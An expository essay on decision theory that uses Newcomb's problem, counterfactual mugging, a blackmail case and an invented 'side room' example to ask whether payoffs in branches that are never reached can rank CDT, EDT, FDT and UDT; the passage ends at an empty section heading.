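# Whether payoffs in branches that are never reached can decide between decision theories

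## What a decision theory recommends for situations that never arise

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a player in a game) should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. A decision theory is a general rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a recommended action. Because the rule is general, it recommends an action for every situation anyone can describe, including situations its followers will never meet. Two such rules can lead to the same behaviour throughout an agent's life and still disagree about a situation that never arises. The question is whether that kind of disagreement can matter, and in particular whether the payoffs in a situation nobody reaches can show that one rule is better than another.

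### Trees, policies and paths

A decision tree is a diagram of everything that could happen. It starts at one point, splits wherever the agent, another party or chance can determine what happens next, and ends in payoffs. Suppose a commuter can take the train or drive. If she drives, the free car park by her office may be full, in which case she can pay $15 for a garage or park on the street and get a $40 fine. The full car park and the two options that follow it form a branch, which is a part of the tree that begins at a particular situation and contains everything that could follow it.

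A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent might face. The commuter has two decisions with two options each, so she has four policies. Two of them begin with taking the train, and they differ only in whether she would use the garage or the street if she had driven and the car park were full. Her mornings are the same under both. The full car park is off the path of these two policies because it never arises while she follows either one. It is on the path of a policy that begins with driving, since it then arises with some probability.

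Game theorists insist that a plan include instructions even for situations that the plan itself rules out, though such instructions seem useless. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) defines a strategy, the usual word in game theory for a policy, as a complete contingent plan that covers even "histories inconsistent with the plan itself". Its example is a game with four dollars. A referee puts one dollar on the table, and player 1 can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If player 1 leaves it, the referee adds a dollar and player 2 has the same choice. The turns alternate in this way until four dollars lie on the table, and if player 2 leaves all four, they go to player 1. Player 1 may have to move twice, so "take now, and take later" and "take now, and leave later" are different strategies. Each earns player 1 exactly one dollar, whatever player 2's strategy is, and the two have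 identical rows in the payoff table. The textbook also proves that, in general, two strategies lead to the same end against every strategy of the other players exactly when they allow the same situations and agree on what to do in them.

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) gave a reason to keep the extra instruction. He argued that a strategy in equilibrium (roughly, a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone) describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan a good one. In the four-dollar game, for example, player 1 takes the first dollar because player 2 would otherwise take two. Player 2 would take two because player 1 would take three at the next turn if player 2 waited. Player 1's plan for the third turn, which never comes, is therefore part of the reason player 1 takes the dollar on the first.

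### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divides the main decision theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. Here, a predictor is anyone or anything that responds to what the agent would do, before the agent does it. This one has been right 99% of the time, and she has already left.

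According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice can't change what is in box B, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the chance that box B is full. So the CDT agent takes both. A good predictor will usually have predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

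Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. If the agent takes only box B, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the average payoff is $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the average payoff is $11,000 (a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000). EDT therefore recommends taking only box B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference between CDT and EDT as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. CDT ranks acts by what they bring about, and EDT ranks them by what they are a sign of.

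Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends that the agent choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in predictions of it. They compare the agent and the prediction to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. It makes little sense to imagine one calculator returning a different sum while the other stays the same, and in their view it makes as little sense to imagine the agent taking both boxes while a competent prediction of the agent stays the same. FDT therefore agrees with EDT here. The two theories differ over correlations that do not run through the agent's reasoning, such as when a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. In that case EDT, on its standard reading, recommends against smoking, but FDT does not.

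Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In its later form, an agent should choose the policy with the best advance expected payoff and follow it whatever the agent then observes. A policy's advance expected payoff is the probability-weighted average payoff of the whole policy, calculated before the agent has observed anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. An agent following UDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

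The question remains open, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds no consensus in sight after more than fifty years of debate. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of two-boxing reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing both boxes full. When the agent does see both boxes full, CDT and EDT agree here in recommending that it take both. The agent can already see the million, so its choice gives it no further evidence about box B, and even EDT ranks $1,001,000 above $1,000,000. FDT and UDT recommend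 leaving the $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both is the rational choice, while granting that nearly all agents who take just one box end up with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000.

### One theory's unreached branch is another's actual situation

In the transparent version, a policy specifies what to do if box B is full and what to do if it is empty. If we assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs, the four possible policies have the following outcomes.

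| If box B is full | If box B is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | Box B full | $1,000,000 |
| Take only B | Take only B | Box B full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Box B empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | Box B empty | $0 |

FDT recommends the policy in the top row, and CDT and EDT recommend the one in the third. All three theories give the same advice about an empty box, where the choice is between $1,000 and nothing, so they disagree only about a full one. A CDT agent never sees a full box, so no one who follows CDT will ever be in a position to take its advice about full boxes. An FDT agent always sees a full box and never an empty one.

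Whether a branch is reached therefore depends on the agent's policy and on how the environment responds to that policy. Anyone who proposes to ignore unreached branches when comparing two theories has to say which theory's unreached branches they mean. If we ignore the branches that a CDT agent never reaches, we leave out CDT's advice about the full box, even though that advice is why the CDT agent sees an empty box.

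A story from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure without the boxes. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will give the agent a lift only if she expects to be paid $1,000 on arrival, when she can no longer enforce the deal. CDT and EDT both say not to pay once in the city. The driver can tell, so agents who follow either theory are left in the desert and never get to choose whether to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this problem and the one with boxes as precisely equivalent, and they find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

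The policies in the top two rows of the table differ only in what they prescribe when box B is empty. Neither policy ever leads to an empty box, so they pay the same, and UDT, which ranks policies only by their average payoff calculated in advance, does not favor either. This tie depends on the predictor being perfect. If the predictor errs once in a hundred times, a one-boxer sometimes finds box B empty, and the instruction to take both boxes in that case adds ten dollars to the average payoff.

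### Three reasons why a branch goes unreached

The examples so far mix different kinds of unreached branch.

Sometimes the agent's own policy rules out the branch. The commuter never faces a full car park because she takes the train. Nobody else is involved or reads her plan, so she could swap her instruction about the garage for the other one without changing anything that happens.

Sometimes a branch is never reached because a predictor or an opponent responds to the agent's policy. In a simple example from LessWrong, Alice says that if Bob steals from her she will hunt him down and beat him up, which would cost her more than the theft. If Bob believes her, he does not steal. The theft never happens because of what Alice's policy tells her to do if it does. If her policy were to let the theft go, Bob would steal. Similarly, a CDT agent never sees the full box because the predictor responds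 to its policy.

In such a case, the action that a policy prescribes in the unreached branch can affect the outcome, even though the payoff there does not. Alice's readiness to hunt Bob down affects what happens to her, but how bad the hunt would be for her does not, because she never carries it out. This is consistent with the theorem about the four-dollar game. *Sequential Games* assumes that no player can observe anything about the others' strategies before choosing, and under that assumption an instruction for a situation that the plan prevents can make no difference. Once somebody reads the plan and acts on it, two plans that are equivalent under the theorem can lead to different outcomes.

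A situation may also fail to arise by chance. The standard case is counterfactual mugging, which Dai wrote out as a short computer program. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so if Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and a policy of refusing leaves $100. UDT therefore pays. CDT and EDT refuse because they evaluate the act after the coin has landed. The tails branch is now as unreachable as any theft from Alice, but before the coin landed it was on the path of the agent's policy, with probability one half.

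Writers often group these cases together as "counterfactual". LessWrong's entry, for instance, uses both Alice's threat and Omega's coin to support the same theory. Yet a person can consistently care about one and not the other, and people who hold the main views do. Someone who scores whole policies in advance counts the $10,000 on tails at half its value and, if Bob is certain to be deterred, gives no weight to Alice's loss from the hunt. Someone who holds that every choice must be right where the agent makes it does the reverse. They ignore the $10,000 once the coin has landed heads, but treat the loss from the hunt as decisive because Alice would face it if Bob did steal. People who want to count only outcomes that can occur will ignore the loss from the hunt, and for the coin they have to say whether they mean "can" before the toss or after it. Others suppose that anyone might slip with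 some small probability (game theorists call such a slip a tremble), so Bob rarely steals but the loss from the hunt still gets a little weight.

### Two questions

The commuter takes the train under either of her two plans. If she had driven and found the car park full, the garage would have cost her $15 and the street $40. Is the plan with the garage better?

The two plans seem to tie on expected payoff, because an average weighted by probability gives no weight to a branch with zero probability. The same goes for two decision theories that differ only in branches that are never reached. Ranking them would require another measure, such as local expected payoff, which is the average payoff of an action on the supposition that its branch has been reached. By that measure, the garage is better by $25.

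Another question is whether that $25 should settle anything, since nobody ever pays or saves it. People who agree on every number in the tree can still disagree about this, because the answer depends on what makes one plan or theory better than another.

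## What expected payoff can and cannot rank

The commuter's two plans for the full car park seem to tie because she never drives. Whether they really do depends on how we calculate the advance expected payoff of a policy:

EU(policy) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | policy) × u(outcome)

EU stands for expected utility, the usual name for this average. P(outcome | policy) is the probability of an outcome if the agent has that policy, and u(outcome) is what the outcome is worth to the agent, measured here in dollars. Suppose the train costs the commuter $2, the car park charges nothing, and it is full one morning in five. Driving and using the garage when the car park is full then costs her an average of 0.2 × $15 = $3 a day. Driving and parking on the street when it is full costs 0.2 × $40 = $8. Both policies that begin with the train cost $2.

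### Why the payoffs in an unreached branch drop out

Two policies that differ only in one branch have the same expected payoff, whatever the payoffs in that branch, if the branch has probability zero under both and nothing in the environment responds to the difference between them. Outside the branch, the agent acts the same way in the same circumstances, so every outcome has the same probability under both policies and adds the same amount to both expected payoffs. Inside the branch, every outcome has probability zero because the branch does, so it adds nothing to either.

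The payoffs must be finite, since zero times infinity has no definite value. Yudkowsky and Soares rule that case out by requiring utilities that keep the expected-payoff sum finite.

If the branch instead has some probability p, the same under both policies, similar reasoning gives the size of the difference between policies A and B:

EU(A) − EU(B) = p × (local expected payoff of A − local expected payoff of B)

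For a commuter who drives, the probability p of reaching the branch is 0.2 and the difference inside it is $25, so the garage plan is better by $5 a day. For a commuter who takes the train, p is zero, so the $25 adds nothing. The policy that does better inside the branch also does better overall if p is above zero, however small, but the two policies tie if p is zero.

Decision theorists disagree about what "if the agent has that policy" means. Yudkowsky and Soares write a single expected-utility formula for CDT, EDT and FDT, with an arrow from act to outcome that each theory interprets differently. The proof works on all these readings because it needs only that the probabilities are equal. But the readings can differ on whether anything responds to the difference between two policies, which matters when there is a predictor. From here on, P(outcome | policy) is the share of agents with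 that policy who would get that outcome, so it includes the predictor's response.

### Ties that no choice of payoffs can break

Game theorists have known about this kind of tie since the early 1950s. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, called two strategies equivalent if they have the same expected payoff whatever the opponents' strategies and the game's payoffs are. Changing only the instruction for a situation that the player's own moves rule out, as in the four-dollar game, gives an equivalent strategy. Thompson also proved a converse for strategies that set the odds of each option separately in each situation. If two such strategies differ in a situation that the player's own moves leave open, one does better than the other for some opponents' strategies and some payoffs.

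The converse fails for a player who picks a whole plan at random before the game starts. Suppose a coin sends the player into a red room or a blue room, and each has a left door and a right door. Ann tosses her own coin beforehand to choose between "left in both rooms" and "right in both rooms". Ben tosses his to choose between "left in red, right in blue" and "right in red, left in blue". Each player enters only one room and has a one-half chance of going left in either room, so Ann and Ben have the same expected payoff whatever the payoffs behind the doors, even though both rooms are on the path.

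Researchers who compute solutions to games use the tie to save work. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes a program for analysing games, defines a reduced strategy as one that leaves out the move in any situation that the player's own earlier move prevents. This cuts the commuter's four policies to three, because the two that begin with the train become one. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) represents a strategy as a list with one entry for each way the game can end. The entry is 1 if the strategy includes all the player's moves that lead to that ending, and 0 otherwise. The commuter's mornings can end with the train, a free space, the garage or the street. Both train policies have the list (1, 0, 0, 0), while driving and using the garage has (0, 1, 1, 0). To get the expected payoff, we multiply each entry by the ending's payoff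 and the probability of the chance events that lead to it, then add the results. For both train policies, the $15 and the $40 are multiplied by zero.

Two policies can also tie because their payoffs happen to match. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, distinguish such ties from those that come from the structure of the game. Strategies that always lead to the same ending must have the same payoff, but strategies that lead to different endings may also have the same payoff. If the street fine were $15, the commuter's two driving policies would tie and a one-dollar change in the fine would separate them, whereas the two train policies tie whatever the fine is.

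Battigalli and colleagues also touch on the assumption behind these results, that nobody can observe a player's strategy. They explain that the order of two moves may matter to the players even if the second mover can't see the first move, because only the first mover can fear or hope that someone is spying.

### The side room with a faulty door

A single-decision example shows what happens when the branch becomes possible and when somebody does spy. Visitors come to a building to collect $1,000,000 at the front desk. A visitor who ends up in a side room loses the million but finds $1,000 on a table. The visitor can take the $1,000, or leave it and get t dollars instead, where t can be any amount, including a negative one. A policy here is an instruction to take or to leave. Inside the room, taking is better if t is below 1,000, and leaving is better if t is above it.

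Suppose that visitors end up in the side room only because of a faulty door. It diverts a visitor with probability e, whatever that visitor would do in the room. The two policies then have these expected payoffs:

EU(take) = (1 − e) × 1,000,000 + e × 1,000

EU(leave) = (1 − e) × 1,000,000 + e × t

Taking is better than leaving by e × (1,000 − t). If t is $1 and the door fails once in a hundred visits, the advantage of taking is $9.99. If it fails once in a million visits, the advantage is about a tenth of a cent. For any e above zero, leaving becomes better once t exceeds $1,000.

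At e = 0, the policies tie for every value of t. They also tie at t = 1,000 for every value of e, because the two amounts in the room are then equal. An extra cent on t would break that tie unless e = 0. Any chance of a fault in the door would break the tie at e = 0. The commuter's tie is more robust than this one. She chooses to stay out of the car park, so her two train policies would still tie if it were full every day.

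### The side room with a perfect predictor

Now suppose the door works, but a predictor at the entrance always knows what each visitor would do in the side room. She sends those who would take the $1,000 to the room, where they take it, and everyone else to the desk, where they collect $1,000,000. Judged in advance, leaving the $1,000 is better than taking it by $999,000. This holds whether t is $1, $5,000 or minus a billion dollars, because only someone who leaves the money in the room would receive t, and everyone who would leave it is sent to the desk.

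The tie result doesn't apply here, because the side room has probability zero for leavers but probability one for takers, and the predictor responds to the difference between them.

CDT agents decide by supposing that they are in the room and comparing t with $1,000. EDT agents do the same if the predictor has a tiny chance of error. When t is $999, such an agent would take the money, so the predictor sends it to the room and it gets $1,000. When t is $1,001, it would leave the money, so it collects $1,000,000 at the desk. Raising t by two dollars therefore makes the agent $999,000 richer, even though it doesn't receive t in either case.

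A CDT agent that chooses its policy after the prediction need not see a mistake in this. It treats its chance of going to the side room as a number e that its choice can no longer change. Taking therefore seems better by e × (1,000 − t), as with the faulty door.

Comparing the acts inside the room is also difficult because, if the predictor never errs, no visitor ever stands in the room and leaves the money. To give that act a payoff, we have to suppose that the predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for supposing this, since a CDT agent considering what it could have done imagines a predictor known to be perfect failing at just that moment. Without some chance of error, EDT cannot assign the act an expected payoff, because it would have to average over cases that have probability zero.

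A small probability gives EDT an answer, but not always a sensible one. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done. An agent hit by a ray needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, a ray is responsible nearly every time it takes the $100, and it then loses $900 overall. So it keeps taking the $1, even though it would have kept the full $100 if it had simply decided to take it. The expected payoff of an act that an agent hardly ever performs therefore depends on what we suppose would lead the agent to perform it, and we may learn little about that from its usual behaviour. The problem states the payoffs in the side room, so this doubt affects only whether the agent could be there at all.

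### The side room with a fallible predictor

Finally, suppose the predictor mistakenly sends 1% of leavers to the side room and lets 1% of takers through to the desk.

EU(leave) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × t = 990,000 + 0.01t

EU(take) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990

Leaving is better in advance if t is above −$97,901,000. One in a hundred leavers now receives t, so raising t by a dollar raises the average payoff of leaving by a cent. For any t between about −$97.9 million and $1,000, leaving is better in advance but taking is better inside the room.

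The threshold depends heavily on how good the predictor is.

| Error rate in both directions | Leaving is better in advance if t is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | no limit |
| 0.1% | −$997,001,000 |
| 1% | −$97,901,000 |
| 10% | −$7,991,000 |
| 40% | −$498,500 |
| 50% | $1,000 |

A predictor who is wrong half the time knows nothing about the visitors, so she is equivalent to a door that fails half the time. The threshold is then $1,000, the same as inside the room.

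The average payoff of an agent that compares the amounts inside the room still jumps when t passes $1,000. Just below that point the agent would take the money and gets $10,990 on average, while just above it the agent would leave the money and gets about $990,010. An agent that scores whole policies in advance changes its instruction at t = −$97,901,000, but its average payoff doesn't jump, because both policies are worth $10,990 there. The same holds for anyone who always picks the larger of two amounts that change gradually, since the amounts are equal at the moment of switching. A jump therefore shows that the agent is choosing by some amount other than its average payoff. The defenders of the two methods disagree about whether it ought to choose by its average payoff.

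### What the agent would do and what it would get

A policy specifies what the agent would do in a branch. This disposition is separate from the payoff the agent would get there. One formula covers all three versions of the side room and shows how the disposition and the payoff each count. In it, r(take) is the probability that a taker ends up in the room, and r(leave) is the probability that a leaver does.

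EU(leave) − EU(take) = [r(take) − r(leave)] × 999,000 − r(leave) × (1,000 − t)

The term with the 999,000 is the value the disposition has because it affects where the visitor goes. With the faulty door, this value is zero because takers and leavers are equally likely to end up in the room. With the perfect predictor, it is the full $999,000, and a leaver's disposition earns all of it in a branch the leaver never enters.

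The amount t appears only in the other part, where we multiply it by the probability that a leaver reaches the room. With the perfect predictor that probability is zero, so changing t alone doesn't affect the visitor's expected payoff. Changing only the visitor's disposition switches it between $1,000 and $1,000,000.

For an agent that compares the amounts inside the room, t also matters because it determines what the agent's theory recommends, and so what the agent would do, which is what the predictor responds to. When the predictor is perfect, the average payoff of a given policy doesn't depend on t. But a theory selects a policy based on the whole description of the problem, including t, so the average payoff of following the theory can depend on an amount that no policy ever delivers. So a comparison of two theories can also depend on t. If t is $1, followers of CDT get $1,000 and followers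 of UDT get $1,000,000. If t is $1,001, both get $1,000,000, although the two theories haven't changed and nobody receives t in either case.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail problem with the same structure. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if the agent would pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. FDT agents would refuse, so she leaves them alone. The $1,000,000 loss corresponds to t because it is the payoff for refusing while the program is running, which never happens with a perfect blackmailer.

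If the blackmailer mistakenly starts the program against 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. Paying always costs $1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (In the paper, FDT agents pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so the intended figure was probably 0.11%.) Once the blackmailer can err, the size of the loss matters to the FDT agent too, weighted by its probability.

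The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis objected that Newcomb's problem and others like it punish rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and unfair if somebody rewards or punishes the agent for the theory behind its behaviour. The predictor at the side room passes this test because she doesn't care why a visitor would take the money. But the visitors she rewards never do the thing she rewards them for, so "how the agent behaves" has to include what the agent would do, which makes the test loose. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a problem that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would. Its payoffs depend only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent is bound to lose.

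### Tie-breaking payoffs on and off the path

People who write decision problems sometimes add a tie-breaking payoff, often a small one, to make one of two otherwise equal options strictly better. Its effect depends on whether anyone receives it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a payoff that agents do receive in their version of Death in Damascus, a problem popularized by Gibbard and Harper. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has perfectly predicted her choice and will be waiting in whichever city she picks. She values survival at $1,000,000, but she will die in either city, so the two options tie. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make fleeing cost $1,000, reasoning that most people would rather spend their last night with loved ones than on a camel. Staying is now better by $1,000, and every agent who flees pays that amount.

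Because of the cost, agents that follow different theories end up with different payoffs. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and loses nothing more. A CDT agent reasons as if Death's whereabouts didn't depend on its choice, so whichever city it expects to choose, the other looks safer. The philosopher James Joyce proposed a way to settle this, under which the agent stays with probability 50.05% and flees to Aleppo with probability 49.95%, at an average cost of $499.50.

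In the side room with a working door and no predictor, the policies of taking and leaving are equal except for the tie-breaking payoff t. Inside the room, t makes one policy better. In advance the policies still tie, because neither gives the agent any chance of reaching the room. A tie-breaking payoff can change the advance ranking of two policies only if at least one of them gives the agent some probability of receiving it.

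Moving the tie-breaking payoff to the front desk wouldn't help, because all visitors do the same thing there and no reward for what they do can favor leavers over takers. A dollar for everyone who would have left the $1,000 would favor leavers, but someone would have to find out what each visitor would have done. We could instead give the door a small chance of failing, as people who assume trembles do. Or we could suppose that a visitor cares about being someone who would have left the money, and count that satisfaction as part of the outcome. The two policies would then lead to different outcomes at the desk, even if the visitor never enters the room.

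With a perfect predictor, adding one cent to a payoff in a branch that is never reached can greatly change how much some agents receive. Suppose t is exactly $1,000. An agent that compares the amounts inside the room is indifferent, so its theory allows it to take or to leave. It gets $1,000 if it is inclined to take and $1,000,000 if it is inclined to leave. If t is one cent higher, the theory requires the agent to leave, so every agent that follows it collects $1,000,000 at the desk and never receives the extra cent.

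## The view that only outcomes that can occur should count

If the door always works and nobody predicts anything, no visitor will ever enter the side room. Suppose leaving the $1,000 there would pay a dollar more than taking it. Some decision theorists think this dollar gives the visitor no reason to prefer either instruction, since people choose in order to get outcomes and no visitor can get this one.

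### Hammond's consequentialism in decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond built a theory of rational choice on the idea that only the consequences of behaviour matter, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), and restated it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). The theory concerns rules that specify the acceptable moves at each decision in a tree. Hammond sets three conditions for such a rule. First, it must cover every finite decision tree, however hypothetical. Second, it must be consistent, meaning that it recommends the same moves in a branch whether we treat the branch as part of a larger tree or as a tree of its own. His reason is that somebody who has arrived at a decision faces only what can still follow it. Third, it must be consequentialist, meaning that if the policies available in two trees would produce the same set of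 probability distributions over outcomes, the rule must select the same distributions from both.

The commuter's two train policies both cost $2 for certain, so they contribute a single item to her list. A consequentialist in this sense compares policies only by what is on the list, and so has no basis for preferring one of these two to the other.

Hammond proved that anyone who meets the three conditions has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and that the ranking satisfies an independence condition:

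αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r exactly when p is at least as good as q

Here p, q and r are lotteries, and α is the nonzero probability of getting p or q instead of r. If small changes in probability also never cause sudden changes in what is acceptable, the person maximizes expected utility. So someone who starts out caring only about consequences ends up using an average that gives no weight to branches with zero probability.

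Hammond's proof doesn't cover branches with zero probability, because he removes them from the tree before he begins. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he explains that without this restriction no consequence would be regrettable. If α is zero in the independence condition, both mixtures give r for certain, so they are equally good. If the condition still held, all lotteries would be equally good, so a million dollars would be no better than one dollar.

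In an earlier paper, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond calls the pruning excusable when one person decides alone, but a burden in games. To check whether a set of plans is an equilibrium, we need to know how the other players would react if someone departed from it, even though that departure has zero probability. If we prune the theft from Alice and Bob's tree because Bob is certain not to steal, we also remove Alice's response to the theft, and that response is the reason he doesn't steal.

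Pruning also applies only to chance moves, not to the agent's own choices. The commuter could drive if she chose to, so the full car park stays in her tree. Consistency then requires her to choose the garage there, because someone who faced only a $15 garage and a $40 fine would choose it. So a rule that meets Hammond's conditions recommends the garage even though both train plans have the same consequences. No choice takes a visitor through a door that never fails, so the side room disappears from the tree. "Can occur" may therefore mean "would occur under some policy the agent could adopt" or "would occur under the policy it has". The full car park can occur in the first sense but not in the second, and the side room behind the working door can't occur in either.

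### Caring about what a friend would have done

In *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games*, Perea works out what consequentialism requires of a player. He assigns a consequence to every combination of the players' strategies. Game theorists usually take this consequence to be the sequence of moves the players actually make. One requirement, respect for outcome-equivalent strategies, applies when a player is certain of the other players' strategies. If two of the player's own strategies would lead to the same consequence against them, the player must be indifferent between the two. If we treat the door as the other player, a visitor who is certain that it works must be indifferent between taking and leaving.

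This requirement alone doesn't justify the usual practice of assigning a utility to each ending of a game. Perea shows that the practice also requires strengths of preference to add up, so that the strength of a player's preference for x over y, plus that for y over z, equals that for x over z. If both requirements hold, utilities at the endings can describe a player, and moves that aren't made don't affect those utilities.

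In his example of someone who does care about an unmade move, you are having a discussion with a friend called Barbara and can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara will either start shouting or teach you a lesson without raising her voice. You are determined to leave, but you might slam the door if you believe she would have shouted, and leave calmly if you believe she wouldn't have. Barbara makes neither move, because you have gone. If consequences include only the moves people make, your ranking of the two ways of leaving depends on something that isn't a consequence of either.

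Perea's remedy is to treat what Barbara would have done as part of the consequence, so that you count as a consequentialist after all. Hammond defends the same kind of extension and would widen the list of consequences to cover everything of ethical relevance. He accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until we fix a particular list, and he would rather argue about what belongs on it. So someone who thinks that only possible outcomes count can still care about an unreached branch if that branch affects an outcome that does occur. A visitor's satisfaction at being someone who would have left the $1,000 is such an outcome, but the amount t is not.

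### Newcomb's problem with two altered payoffs

In *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, Oesterheld (2017) applies this view to Newcomb's problem. He starts by noting that the solution seems obvious to both sides, yet they disagree about it, which leaves little hope of settling anything less basic. The principle in the title, that changing the payoff of an impossible outcome shouldn't change what the agent ought to do, looks even harder to deny than either side's solution.

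If the predictor is perfect, two of the four combinations in Newcomb's problem cannot occur. The LessWrong post *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* replaces their payoffs with the words "not possible". We can instead give them new payoffs:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | Impossible: was $0, now $2,000 |
| Take both | Impossible: was $1,001,000, now $0 | $1,000 |

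With the original payoffs, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether B is full or empty, so CDT recommends it. With the new payoffs, taking only B is better by $1,000,000 if B is full and by $1,000 if it is empty, so CDT recommends that. But in both versions, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. The CDT agent changes its choice because of two payoffs that nobody can receive, and ends up $999,000 richer, as it did in the side room. EDT and FDT recommend taking only B throughout.

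The principle applies only if the predictor is perfect. If she errs 1% of the time, the change raises the average payoff of one-boxing from $990,000 to $990,020 and lowers that of two-boxing from $11,000 to $990. CDT still reverses its advice, but all four outcomes are now possible, so the principle no longer counts against it. Extending the criticism to this case would require claiming that an outcome should count only in proportion to its probability given the act. EDT weighs outcomes this way, so a defender of CDT has no reason to grant the claim. The perfect case is still informative, because CDT compares the columns in the same way whatever the error rate.

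Defenders of CDT can reply that each entry in the table is the payoff an act would bring about. Suppose an agent takes only box B and finds the million. The entry of $1,001,000 means that the agent would have received another $1,000 by taking both boxes, which is true because of what the boxes contain, even if no agent ever takes both. In the altered problem, something would have to destroy the million if the agent reached for both boxes, so CDT's advice changes because the effects of the agent's acts have changed.

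Kment generalizes this way of judging acts in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. On Kment's account, an act's merit depends on how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything the decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. The decision doesn't affect the contents of the boxes, so if box B is full, the relevant world for taking both boxes is one where box B is still full and the predictor was wrong.

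The two sides draw different decision trees. A defender of CDT starts the tree with a chance move that fills box B with some probability, and the agent chooses afterwards. All four outcomes are possible in that tree, and altering two of the payoffs changes the distributions the agent can choose from, so Hammond's conditions allow the advice to change. A critic lists what agents with each policy get, and that list contains $1,000,000 and $1,000 in both versions, so the advice has to stay the same. Both sides can therefore accept that impossible outcomes are irrelevant while disagreeing about which outcomes are impossible.

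### Which outcomes are impossible, and when

A reply to *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* objects that nobody could decide anything without considering the impossible. In an example adapted from Drescher, a rational person who can see traffic will not walk into the street, and has declined to do so on each of a hundred occasions. We might call it impossible that they will, but they stay on the pavement because of what would happen if they did.

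In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs counterpossibles, which are suppositions that are logically impossible. If an agent is a deterministic program, only one of its options is consistent with what the program does. If the agent ignored every impossible outcome, it would have nothing to compare that option with.

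The principle avoids this objection if we call an outcome impossible only when no policy available to the agent would lead to it. Being run over then counts, because a policy of stepping into the street would lead to it. Taking only box B and finding it empty doesn't count, because a perfect predictor fills box B for everyone who would take only that box.

But this definition has an awkward result when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent sees a full box B and knows the predictor is perfect. No policy leads to $1,001,000, so taking both boxes has no possible outcome, and the definition selects taking only B because no other option remains. Anyone who thinks the agent should also take the $1,000 will reject the definition.

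Whether an outcome is impossible also depends on what the agent knows when it decides, so a defender of the principle has to say at what time the outcome must be impossible. If that time is the moment of decision, the agent in counterfactual mugging should keep its $100.

An agent that knows it can't get a certain outcome has some foreknowledge of how things will turn out. David Lewis thought decisions with foreknowledge were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow replies that they create no new problem for CDT, because some of the supposed problem cases aren't problems at all and the others aren't specific to CDT.

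### Risks already borne

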